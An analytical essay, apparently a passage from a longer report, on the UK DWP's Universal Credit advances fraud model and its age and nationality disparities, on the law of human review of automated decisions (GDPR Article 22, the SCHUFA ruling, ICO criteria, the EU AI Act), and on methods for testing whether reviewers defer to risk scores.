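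This is good evidence that the reviewers didn't simply rubber-stamp the model's referrals, but much weaker evidence that they judged them well. They might have refused 48 percent of the older group's referrals or 5 percent, and those would be very different kinds of review. The department also counts a referral as "correct" if a reviewer refused the advance, whether or not anyone later established fraud, so its measure of the model's precision depends on the judgements in question. A reviewer who approved older couples because they seemed respectable, and refused young single men because they didn't, could have produced similar figures without reading much of the evidence.

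We can learn less about the reviewers from the nationality figures. The model was more than twice as likely to refer a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national, and reviewers refused about the same share of referrals from each group (the ratio was 0.97, not significantly different from 1). Perhaps reviewers examined both groups carefully and found similar amounts of fraud. But the ratio would also have been close to 1 if they had refused nearly every referral, or if they were as biased against non-UK nationals as the model seemed to be.

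The first figure matters to claimants regardless of what the reviewers were doing. Because refusal rates were equal, a non-UK national was also more than twice as likely as a UK national to have the model flag a request that a reviewer then approved. Someone aged 55 to 65 was at least 2.8 times as likely as someone aged 35 to 44 to have this happen, and probably more, since reviewers approved a larger share of the older group's referrals.

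DWP's own test was rather lenient. It treated a result as "good" if a group's referral and refusal figures were both above 1 or both below 1. Couples passed because both of their figures were below 1. But the model referred couples nearly as often as single people, while reviewers refused them only about a quarter as often, which suggests that the model was referring many couples who had done nothing wrong.

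The model failed the test for the three groups aged 45 and over. The department admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for these groups and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

### Is the model 2.9 times as effective as chance?

The department's main argument for the model is that it finds fraud about three times as well as random sampling. The department divided the share of high-risk requests that reviewers refused by the share they refused in a control sample, which gave 2.9.

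The control sample contained both low-risk and high-risk requests, which DWP says it combined "in equal proportions". The obvious reading is half and half, but this can't be right. Suppose reviewers refused 30 percent of the high-risk requests and none of the low-risk ones. They would then have refused 15 percent of the mixed sample, and the model would be twice as effective. In general, if *H* is the refusal rate for high-risk requests and *L* the rate for low-risk ones, the ratio is

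*H* ÷ ((*H* + *L*) ÷ 2) = 2*H* ÷ (*H* + *L*)

which cannot exceed 2, barring a fluke in the sampling. "Equal proportions" must therefore mean that the department sampled both kinds at the same rate, say one in every hundred, or else it weighted the results afterwards. Either way, the sample would stand for all the requests that the model scored.

On that reading, if the model flags 2 percent of requests, the figure of 2.9 implies that reviewers refused the low-risk control cases about a third as often as the high-risk ones. If they refused 15 percent of the high-risk requests, they would have refused about 5 percent of the low-risk ones. The 15 percent is invented, but it fits the department's estimate that fraud and error account for between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion it pays in advances. In a year with a million requests, nearly 50,000 of those that the department approved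 automatically would have failed a review. Either the model misses a lot of fraud, or reviewers refuse a fair number of honest people, or both.

A ratio of 2.9 is also modest. If a model with that ratio referred 5 percent of claims, it would catch about 15 percent of the false ones, compared with half in the example of 10,000 claims.

The comparison still does the reviewers some credit. They refused high-risk requests more often without knowing which ones the model had rated high-risk, so they can't have been following the score. They and the model must have been responding to some of the same features of the claims. Those features might be signs of fraud, or they might reflect officials' old habits, because the department trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, many of which officials had presumably decided.

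### Savings, and what the department withholds

In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. In that time, reviewers refused about 7,000 requests that the model identified as high-risk, or about 2,300 a year. The average saving was therefore at most about £700 per refusal.

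The department's fairness assessment credits the model with helping to more than halve the scale of advances fraud since the audit office's 2020 report. By Schofield's figures, the model's direct contribution could only have been small. Estimated advances fraud was £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen between those years. He argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud indirectly, which is plausible, since fraudsters who expect a check may not bother to apply. But he did not estimate how much of that was due to the model.

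Schofield also told MPs that the department could not give precise statistics on advances fraud because it had no formal random enquiry programme to measure it. This is odd, because its reviewers already decide a random sample of requests. Perhaps the sample is too small, or perhaps reviewers decide urgent requests too hastily to measure fraud reliably. If haste is the problem, the figure of 2.9 is also less reliable, because it rests on the same decisions.

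The model's cost is also unclear. Trendall asked the department whether the model had saved more than it cost, but the department did not say. A spokesperson replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call".

The department published its register entry in December 2025, after years of pressure from campaigners. Trendall counted 17 fields that the department had withheld under a freedom of information exemption for material that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a fraudster who knew which details raised a score could change them. But the withheld fields include how often the department uses the model, and without the number of referrals, outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate from the 7,000 refusals. It is hard to see how knowing that rate would help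 a fraudster.

DWP entered "N/A" under "required training". This may be partly justified, because staff who aren't supposed to know about the model can't be trained to use it. But they still need to know how to tell a fraudulent request from a confused one, and the entry has no information about that. Currie and Spring found that the department had also refused to release staff training manuals for the wider intelligence service that runs the model.

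### Critics, the department and a watchdog

Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes the model, which scores almost a million requests a year, as "riddled with algorithmic bias". The civil liberties group wants the government to stop using any such tool that has unexplained bias. The department itself concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment.

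The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are hard to reconcile with "minimal". The department points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble the honest requests of some group. Currie and Spring quote a similar explanation from a 2023 audit office report, that fraudsters tend to say they are over 25 because this entitles them to more money. But if the model flagged so many older people because fraudsters were posing as them, reviewers would presumably have refused those requests more often than others. They refused them much less often, so the explanation would hold only if reviewers were failing to spot the impostors.

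Some of the disparities that Big Brother Watch lists are less worrying. For example, it lists reported illness, but in 2024–25 the model was far less likely to refer people who had reported an illness than people who hadn't.

A larger gap is that the department tested only age among the characteristics that equality law protects. It would not use its data on others, such as ethnicity, because fewer than 70 percent of flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, according to Trendall. The department is reasonably cautious about patchy data, since people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer, but it could still commission a smaller study with better data. Until it does, its assurance about discrimination covers very little.

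The Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had given little detail about the safeguards and had not published the results of its fairness analysis. Caroline Selman, a researcher at the charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. In a 2023 ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, the department declined to publish the results of its trials because it said fraudsters could use them. It has since published some of the information it withheld then.

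The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens who live in Britain under the Brexit agreements, looked into the model after hearing concerns about nationality. Its officials visited the department and saw classified material. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026) concluded that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, that the safeguards are effective, and that these citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. The authority took no further action.

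This finding deserves some weight, because the authority saw evidence the public can't see. But leaving nationality out of a model doesn't stop it from flagging one nationality more than another, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. The 2.27 figure shows that the Advances model treated non-UK nationals differently, whatever its inputs were. The disparity may mostly affect people from outside Europe, in which case the authority could be right about the citizens it protects, but its published summary doesn't give separate figures for them.

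All the published ratios describe the model before the promised retraining. Trendall reported in April 2026 that the department would explain the changes in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the Public Accounts Committee on 3 September, concerns that assessment.

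In October Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives none of these figures and states that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This may be true of the Advances model, which sends requests to an employee for a check and not to a fraud investigator. But the department's register entry describes the model's output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent.

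### The department's other risk models

In a 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, a minister described the Advances model as the only machine-learning model in live use at scale. The department had also piloted four other models for Universal Credit to detect undeclared partners, misreported self-employment earnings, incorrect housing costs and undeclared savings.

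Housing Benefit has its own scoring tool, the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, which gives every recipient a risk score and uses it to flag claims for review, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. Big Issue reported that poor algorithmic judgement had led to wrongful investigations of 200,000 people. That is a lot of people, but the number alone doesn't show that the tool works badly, because even a useful model can refer mostly legitimate claims. Judging the tool would also require knowing how many reviews found an error and how many would have if claims had been selected at random.

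Some of the department's harshest measures have involved no risk model. Its Risk Review Team, for example, checks Universal Credit claims against other records. Currie and Spring cite a 2022 parliamentary answer stating that the department had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221. Most of the suspicions may have been correct, or many people may have given up when their payments stopped. As with the IRS's unanswered audit letters, the totals don't show which explanation is right.

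The department also uses a model to help people. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes this model, which identifies child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that it keeps another 715 cases a month out of arrears. Caseworkers who trust this model too much will mostly waste their own time.

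The stakes are higher in Targeted Case Reviews, in which around 6,000 staff check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. In November 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department promised that staff would always make the decisions. Researchers at York Law School's Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21 percent of reviews find a payment error. A good model could raise that share and spare many people an intrusive review.

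## What the law counts as a human decision

When an agency promises that a person makes every final decision, it is often trying to satisfy the law as well as the public. In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

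Article 22 allows an organisation to automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and includes safeguards. But the article doesn't apply if an official really makes the decision, so a lot depends on how much the official has to do. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European data protection regulators wrote in 2017 that a token review was not enough.

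### When a score is itself the decision

A German woman, whom the courts call OQ, failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

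In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the term "decision" was broad enough to include a probability calculated by software. Banks relied on this score so heavily that a low one led them to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court therefore treated the calculation itself as an automated decision about OQ.

The Court was worried that there would be a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

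As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score became a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. If lenders had regularly ignored low scores, the same score might have been only information. A benefits agency's written procedure is therefore not enough to establish whether its model makes decisions, because that depends partly on what staff do with the scores. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and it took the facts about the banks from the German court that had referred the case.

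### A benefit referral and a tax audit

Suppose, with invented figures, that Amsterdam's screeners had sent investigators 95 of every 100 applications that Smart Check labelled "investigation-worthy", and the city had eventually refused 40 of them. The label would have largely determined who was investigated, but not who got the benefit. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the label might then have counted as an automated decision to investigate people without counting as a decision to refuse them.

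Article 22 would still apply only if an investigation significantly affected the applicant. She would have a good case that it did, given how intrusive Amsterdam's investigations could be. Someone whose Universal Credit advance was flagged but approved would have a much weaker case, because the typical delay was one day.

A recent fine gives some support to people whose payments stop during a check. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (European Data Protection Board, October 2026), Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them poorly. Some suspensions were temporary, but drivers lost their Uber income during them. A benefits agency whose software stops payments on suspicion does something similar. Uber has appealed. The Dutch regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, so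 the case doesn't help settle how much human review would have been enough.

Amsterdam's lawyers could also have argued that SCHUFA involved three parties. A city that produces the score and decides the claim can explain both, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. The distinction is fair, but the Court also warned that organisations could get around Article 22 if the law treated a score as only a preparatory step. A single agency could get around it as easily as a bank and a credit bureau could.

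If a European tax authority treated the grandmother in the earlier example as the IRS did, the freeze on her refund would probably count as an automated decision with a significant effect. The software's selection of her return is harder to classify, because a letter asking for proof takes her time and worries her but does not change what she owes.

Neither step would necessarily be illegal. National law can authorise automated decisions, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose. The Court held in SCHUFA that such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, explain their position and challenge the decision. Under such a law, a tax authority can let software decide first and involve a person only when a taxpayer asks.

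Article 22 also gives agencies an incentive to add a human reviewer, because the GDPR guarantees people meaningful information about the logic of a decision only when the decision is automated. In a 2025 case, Rijo reports, the Court ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that it must put any claim of trade secrecy to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. If an agency adds a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful, the claimant can no longer be sure of getting this explanation. She may well prefer a careful official to an explanation of the software, but if the official merely follows the score, she gets neither a careful review nor a guaranteed explanation.

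### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D define a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now make significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. (British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.)

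The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An agency therefore risks less than before by admitting that its software makes the decisions.

The most detailed account of the test is the ICO's draft of 31 March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). It sets out five criteria for the person involved. The reviewer should examine the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained well enough to understand the system's logic and limits, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

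The reviewer has to do this for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they would leave some people's cases unchecked. An organisation can't count the staff who designed the system or typed in the data as human involvement in the decision. It should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

ICO lists approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, among decisions with a legal effect. On that reading, DWP probably makes automated decisions when it automatically approves unflagged requests for Universal Credit advances, although it maintains that its model makes none. The random control cases don't change this, because they are spot checks. Few claimants will complain about being approved, however. In the parallel rules for criminal investigations, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), Parliament counted only adverse legal effects.

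Blind review also fits the criteria awkwardly, because DWP can't train reviewers in the logic and limits of a model that it hides from them. An agency that followed ICO's list literally might tell reviewers about the model and show them its output, which they could then defer to. DWP could reasonably reply that the reviewer decides the request from the file, with no machine output to understand. That seems right for the refusal, but it doesn't address the referral, which involves no person.

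Hiding scores in only some cases raises a different legal problem. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined systems that withhold a prediction from the official when it is too uncertain. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are scarce in the training data, so officials would more often decide those groups' cases unaided, perhaps more slowly and less consistently. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show the prediction with a warning flag, though they are unsure whether the flag would improve decisions. Their examples are consumer credit and reoffending, but the argument would also apply to benefits. DWP avoids this problem by hiding the score in every case.

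A reviewer could meet all five of the ICO's criteria and still accept the machine's result every time. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. It doesn't say in the example whether the manager asked the employee about the lateness or had ever reviewed such a flag and decided against a warning.

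The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO planned to finish the guidance in summer 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

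### The EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human reviewer really decides the case. The EU's AI Act of 2024, however, classes certain systems as "high-risk" whether or not a person reviews their output, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. An agency might argue that it uses a fraud score only to choose whom to check, not to evaluate eligibility. That argument looks weak for a tool such as Smart Check, which screened people as they applied.

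The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never systems that profile people, and scoring a claimant from her personal data is profiling. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May but had not adopted a final version by 20 November. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the draft confirms that human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

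Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This definition is broader than the researchers' because it includes cases where a reviewer relies on a score automatically and turns out to be right. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

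The Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but people who are aware of a bias may still give in to it. Smart Check had explained labels and trained staff, so it would have done fairly well under Article 14, yet it is still unclear whether its screeners deferred to the label. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and even there it allows exceptions.

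These duties mostly do not apply to tax authorities. Annex III has no entry for choosing whom to audit, and according to the Act's preamble, systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement systems, which are often high-risk. However, the benefits entry, point 5(a), applies to any public authority. The Dutch tax administration, for example, ran the country's childcare benefit scheme, and a model that scored such claims today would presumably fall under that entry even though a tax office operated it.

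No benefits agency has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a few days before that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 (amending regulation, EUR-Lex). Public authorities that already have a system in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change its design before the 2030 deadline. The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. According to Legal 500, organisations must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

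US tax law requires a supervisor to approve many IRS penalties in writing, but exempts those "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the US Tax Court held that a couple's penalty fell under this exemption because software had determined it without an examiner. The penalty therefore received less human review than it would have if an employee had proposed it.

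### Ben Green's objection, and a reply

Reviewers may not be able to do the job that all these rules give them. Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, made this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and some required meaningful human input. Green argued that all of them depended on people being able to oversee algorithms, an ability people had not been shown to have. In the experiments he reviewed, people often failed to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and neither explanations nor training had reliably solved the problem.

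He also argued that the policies did harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can cite its reviewers to justify using a doubtful model, and when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on a junior official who had little chance of spotting the error. This second argument partly depends on the first, since the agency's reassurance would be justified if reviewers caught most mistakes. But even an excellent reviewer can't undo an unfair referral, such as the extra checks on non-UK nationals whose Universal Credit advances were later approved by reviewers.

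ICO's draft partly answers Green's complaint about superficial review by asking for reviewers with authority and training, and for review at the right time. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also relied on instructing the reviewer when it allowed judges to use a reoffending score, provided the score was not the sole basis for the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that those warnings make judges much more sceptical, partly because a judge who has seen a score tends to anchor on it.

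One can accept most of Green's case, and even suppose that reviewers are no more accurate than the model alone, and still want a named official to make the decision so that somebody has to give reasons and answer for them. If a refusal letter says that a claimant's landlord denied she lived at the address, she can try to disprove it, but a score of 0.83 gives her nothing specific to dispute. Counsel notes that British claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any benefit decision they can appeal, and that too little human oversight may mean the department has unlawfully fettered its discretion or handed it over to a machine.

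This reply is stronger where the law leaves something to an official's judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. It is weaker for routine cases, because some of the protections it relies on don't need a reviewer. The Social Security Act 1998 already permits computers to make benefit decisions, while presuming that humans are responsible for the computers. Parliament can also give people a right to reasons and an appeal when a computer decides. A reviewer might still notice, before the refusal goes out, that the landlord had confused two tenants. But that is a gain in accuracy, so arguing for review on this ground requires the evidence that Green found missing.

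The reasons given for a refusal can also mislead. A reviewer who went along with a score can still write a letter that cites facts from the file, and the claimant will then dispute those facts without learning that the score led to the refusal. And an appeal does not help a person whom investigators visited and then cleared, because she has no refusal to appeal.

Green proposed putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the tool and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win approval through a democratic process. An agency that accepted this could still keep a named official so that people can get reasons for a decision and appeal it. But it couldn't cite her as a protection against the model's mistakes until it had tested whether she catches them. Neither the ICO's criteria nor Article 14 requires such a test.

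## How to tell whether a reviewer judges independently

A regulator could check many of the legal requirements with a form. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest items it might include, such as whether the overseer has had training and knows that people tend to over-trust AI. They also describe a way to get the kind of evidence Green asked for, which is to have staff oversee a system for a set period and to count how many of its errors they catch. This test costs far more than a form, and a result from one office may not hold in another, or in the same office after the model changes. The agency also has to decide what to measure.

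### A definition of independence

Suppose one could hold the case file fixed and change only the score on the screen. A reviewer judges independently of the score if the probability of each decision stays the same. For any file *f* and any two scores *s* and *t*,

P(refuse | file *f*, shown *s*) = P(refuse | file *f*, shown *t*)

The definition uses probabilities because the same official might decide the same file differently from one day to the next. It has to hold the file fixed because high scores usually come with more suspicious files. Even a reviewer who never sees the scores will tend to refuse high-scoring claims more often, as DWP's reviewers did.

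In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) measure departures from independence with "algorithmic sensitivity", the average change in decisions when officials see a more favourable score for the same person. If officials approve 40 percent of people when they see the better score and 30 percent when they see the worse one, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. The measure doesn't require knowing which decisions were right, so it suits agencies that seldom learn the truth about a claim. A clear effect disproves independence, but the average could be zero even when staff aren't independent, if half follow the score and the other half react against it.

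Independence is also different from good judgement. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin is independent of the score, but a sensible reviewer often takes the score into account. Suppose that half of the claims with very high scores are false, but only a tenth of those just above the threshold are. A reviewer has one claim from each group, with identical files. Both files contain a letter that is three times as likely to appear in a false claim as in a legitimate one. For the claim with the very high score, the letter raises the odds that it is false from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent. For the claim just above the threshold, it raises them from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25 percent. The reviewer therefore has good reason to treat the two claims differently.

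(This works only if the letter and the score are separate evidence. If the claim scored highly because of an odd address, and the letter is about the same address, she would be counting one fact twice.)

To detect automation bias, researchers need files in which the evidence contradicts the score. If a current tenancy agreement and bank statements clear the claimant, a high score should make almost no difference to the decision. The invented figures below show how often three reviewers might refuse a claim.

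| Reviewer | Unclear file, low score | Unclear file, high score | File clears claimant, low score | File clears claimant, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 40% | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Gives it sensible weight | 25% | 55% | 2% | 3% |
| Has automation bias | 25% | 55% | 2% | 40% |

The last two reviewers behave the same way on unclear files, so a researcher who tested them only on those files would find that neither was independent but wouldn't learn which one was dangerous.

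*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A reviewer makes the first kind by refusing a legitimate claim because of a wrong high score, and the second by failing to act on a problem because the system didn't flag it. An agency can hardly test for these errors if its reviewers see only referred cases.

### Two reviewers with the same queue

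In the earlier example, an agency refers 500 claims, of which 100 are false. Suppose two reviewers each decide all 500.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims refused, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Legitimate claims refused, out of 400 | 20 | 100 |
| All refusals | 110 | 190 |
| Overrides (referred claims approved) | 78% | 62% |
| Correct decisions | 94% | 78% |
| Model's precision if every refusal counts as fraud | 22% | 38% |
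| Model's true precision | 20% | 20% |

The agency can't fill in the first two rows unless it establishes the truth about each claim. But it can see that the model looks nearly twice as precise when B reviews the claims. A manager who judged the system by its apparent precision would therefore prefer B, even though she stops no more fraud than A and refuses five times as many honest people.

Both reviewers override the model in most cases, but that doesn't show that they judge independently, because someone who cleared most of the queue at random would do the same. Nor does high agreement show that a reviewer defers to the model. In the simulated IRS audits where 96.5 percent of the selected returns contained errors, an examiner who worked without the scores and made no mistakes would have agreed with the model 96.5 percent of the time.

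B might be a strict official who would have refused the same 190 claims without seeing any scores, so the table doesn't establish that she defers to the model.

To tell whether a reviewer judges independently, one needs to know what she would have decided without the machine's recommendation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine's recommendation when it differs from her own judgement. When the two agree, her decision doesn't show which she followed.

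Suppose that B, working without the model, would have made the same decisions as A. She would have refused 110 claims and disagreed with the model about the other 390. After seeing the model's labels, she changes 80 of these 390 decisions, all of them mistakenly. Her reliance is therefore 80 out of 390, or 21 percent, although she agrees with the model on 38 percent of all the claims.

Another reviewer could also change her mind in 80 cases, but those cases could include the 10 false claims she would otherwise have missed. She would rely on the model as much as B does and make better decisions. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss from relying on the model too much or too little and the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. Telling B to trust the model less would address only the first loss.

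Agencies can also check how often reviewers reject or correct a model's output, their reasons, and the time they spend, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends. The paper warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and suggests reading individual cases as well. Time logs are most useful for identifying reviews that were too short, such as a decision on a forty-page file after thirty seconds. A longer review isn't proof of independent judgment, because an official may spend an hour looking for reasons to agree with the score.

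Before Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for child protection, it expected its screeners to consult families' records but couldn't confirm that they did, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). If a county like that later found its screeners following the score, it couldn't assume that they had read the records before the score was introduced.

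### How deference gets into the model

The error in the model's apparent precision is more serious if the agency trains its next model on the refusals. The training data would then label honest claimants as fraudulent in 20 of A's 110 refusals and 100 of B's 190.

Suppose that many of B's 100 live in crowded flats with several unrelated adults. The new model learns that crowded flats predict fraud and refers more people who live in them. The next queue of 500 might then contain only 80 false claims. B again refuses 90 percent of the false claims, which is 72. She now refuses 30 percent of the 420 legitimate ones, which is 126, up from 25 percent, because more of them resemble the claims she refused before. She refuses 198 claims in all. The agency would probably announce an improvement because the model's apparent precision has risen from 38 to about 40 percent, but its true precision has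 fallen from 20 to 16 percent.

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, analyse this loop mathematically. In their framework, each model learns from decisions people made with the previous model's help. If people improve on the model's answers, each new model is better until the gains stop, but if they make the answers worse, each new model is worse. An organisation that measures its model only against its own staff's decisions can't tell which is happening.

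Sühr and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,408 people each solved ten puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. The participants often improved on the model's suggestions. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers estimated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92 percent of the best possible value, so feedback needn't do harm. Unlike a benefits reviewer, though, the participants could easily compare their own answer with the suggestion by adding up the values, and some still submitted the worse of the two.

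Medical researchers have found that ordinary monitoring can miss this kind of decline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes work on hospital records where repeatedly updating a model could raise its false positive rate while a standard measure of overall accuracy looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated the effect of doctors trusting a model too much. In one scenario, this considerably delayed the discovery that the model was failing high-risk patients, but in another it made little difference. Treating a patient hides what would have happened without treatment. Similarly, refusing a claim can hide the claimant's honesty, because someone who gives up after a refusal never gets to prove it.

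Hiding the score from reviewers, as DWP does, keeps their deference to it out of the training data, but other mistakes still get in. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes an insurer whose investigators could unconsciously introduce their own biases when they checked a model's fraud predictions. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify decisions, or at least training only on decisions that are very likely to be right. For a benefits agency, the second option might mean excluding refusals where the claimant never replied.

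### Varying the score at random

In the most direct test of independence, researchers show officials the same files with randomly assigned scores and compare their decisions. Because the scores are random, they must have caused any difference in decisions that is too large to be due to chance. If the researchers also include files that clearly contradict the score, they can distinguish automation bias from sensible use of the score.

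On live claims, this would mean deliberately giving some people a worse score than the model gave them, which Lee and colleagues consider ethically impermissible. One alternative is to use invented or closed cases, although officials may take less or more care when they know that nobody's money is at stake. Another is to build two models of similar accuracy and randomly choose which one's score to display, as Lee and colleagues did in college admissions, so that nobody gets a score from a model known to be inferior.

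The two-model test can detect an effect only among people whom the models score differently. If it finds no effect, officials may be ignoring the scores, or they may take them seriously but disregard modest differences. In the second case, they could still defer to a score that was badly wrong.

A test also needs many cases. If officials refuse 30 percent of claims with a low score and 40 percent of those with a high one, an agency would need about 350 claims in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. For a gap of only two percentage points, it would need more than 8,000 in each. An agency could test its staff as a whole this way, but seldom a single reviewer.

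Researchers can also miss an effect by recording only the final decision. Suppose officials respond to a high score by demanding three more documents, then approve the claim two weeks later. The approval rate would be unchanged, but the claimant would have gone without money in the meantime. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) raises the same problem for studies that assume a recommendation affects people only through a yes-or-no decision, because the recommendation may also change an official's effort or timing.

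### Jumps at a threshold

Claims that score 0.79 and 0.81 are usually very similar. If the screen turns from amber to red at 0.80 and refusals jump there, the colour probably caused the jump. An agency can run this test on its existing records because it doesn't require changing any scores.

The test works only if the label is the only thing that changes at the threshold. At Smart Check's threshold of 0.56, the department that handled the application also changed, so a jump in refusals could have come from the label or from what investigators found. The test mostly can't work for the IRS's audit selection or DWP's advances, because no reviewer examines most of the cases below the threshold.

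Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, dealt with a similar problem in Kentucky's criminal courts. Officials there gave each arrested person up to 24 risk points, and judges heard only whether the total was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without a money payment for anyone rated low or moderate (13 points or fewer). Because the rating also changed from moderate to high at 14 points, comparing people with 13 and 14 points would have mixed up the effects of the rating and the recommendation. Albright therefore compared the gap in lenient decisions between the two groups before and after the law. She also allowed for judges who had previously ignored the ratings. The recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for people near the line.

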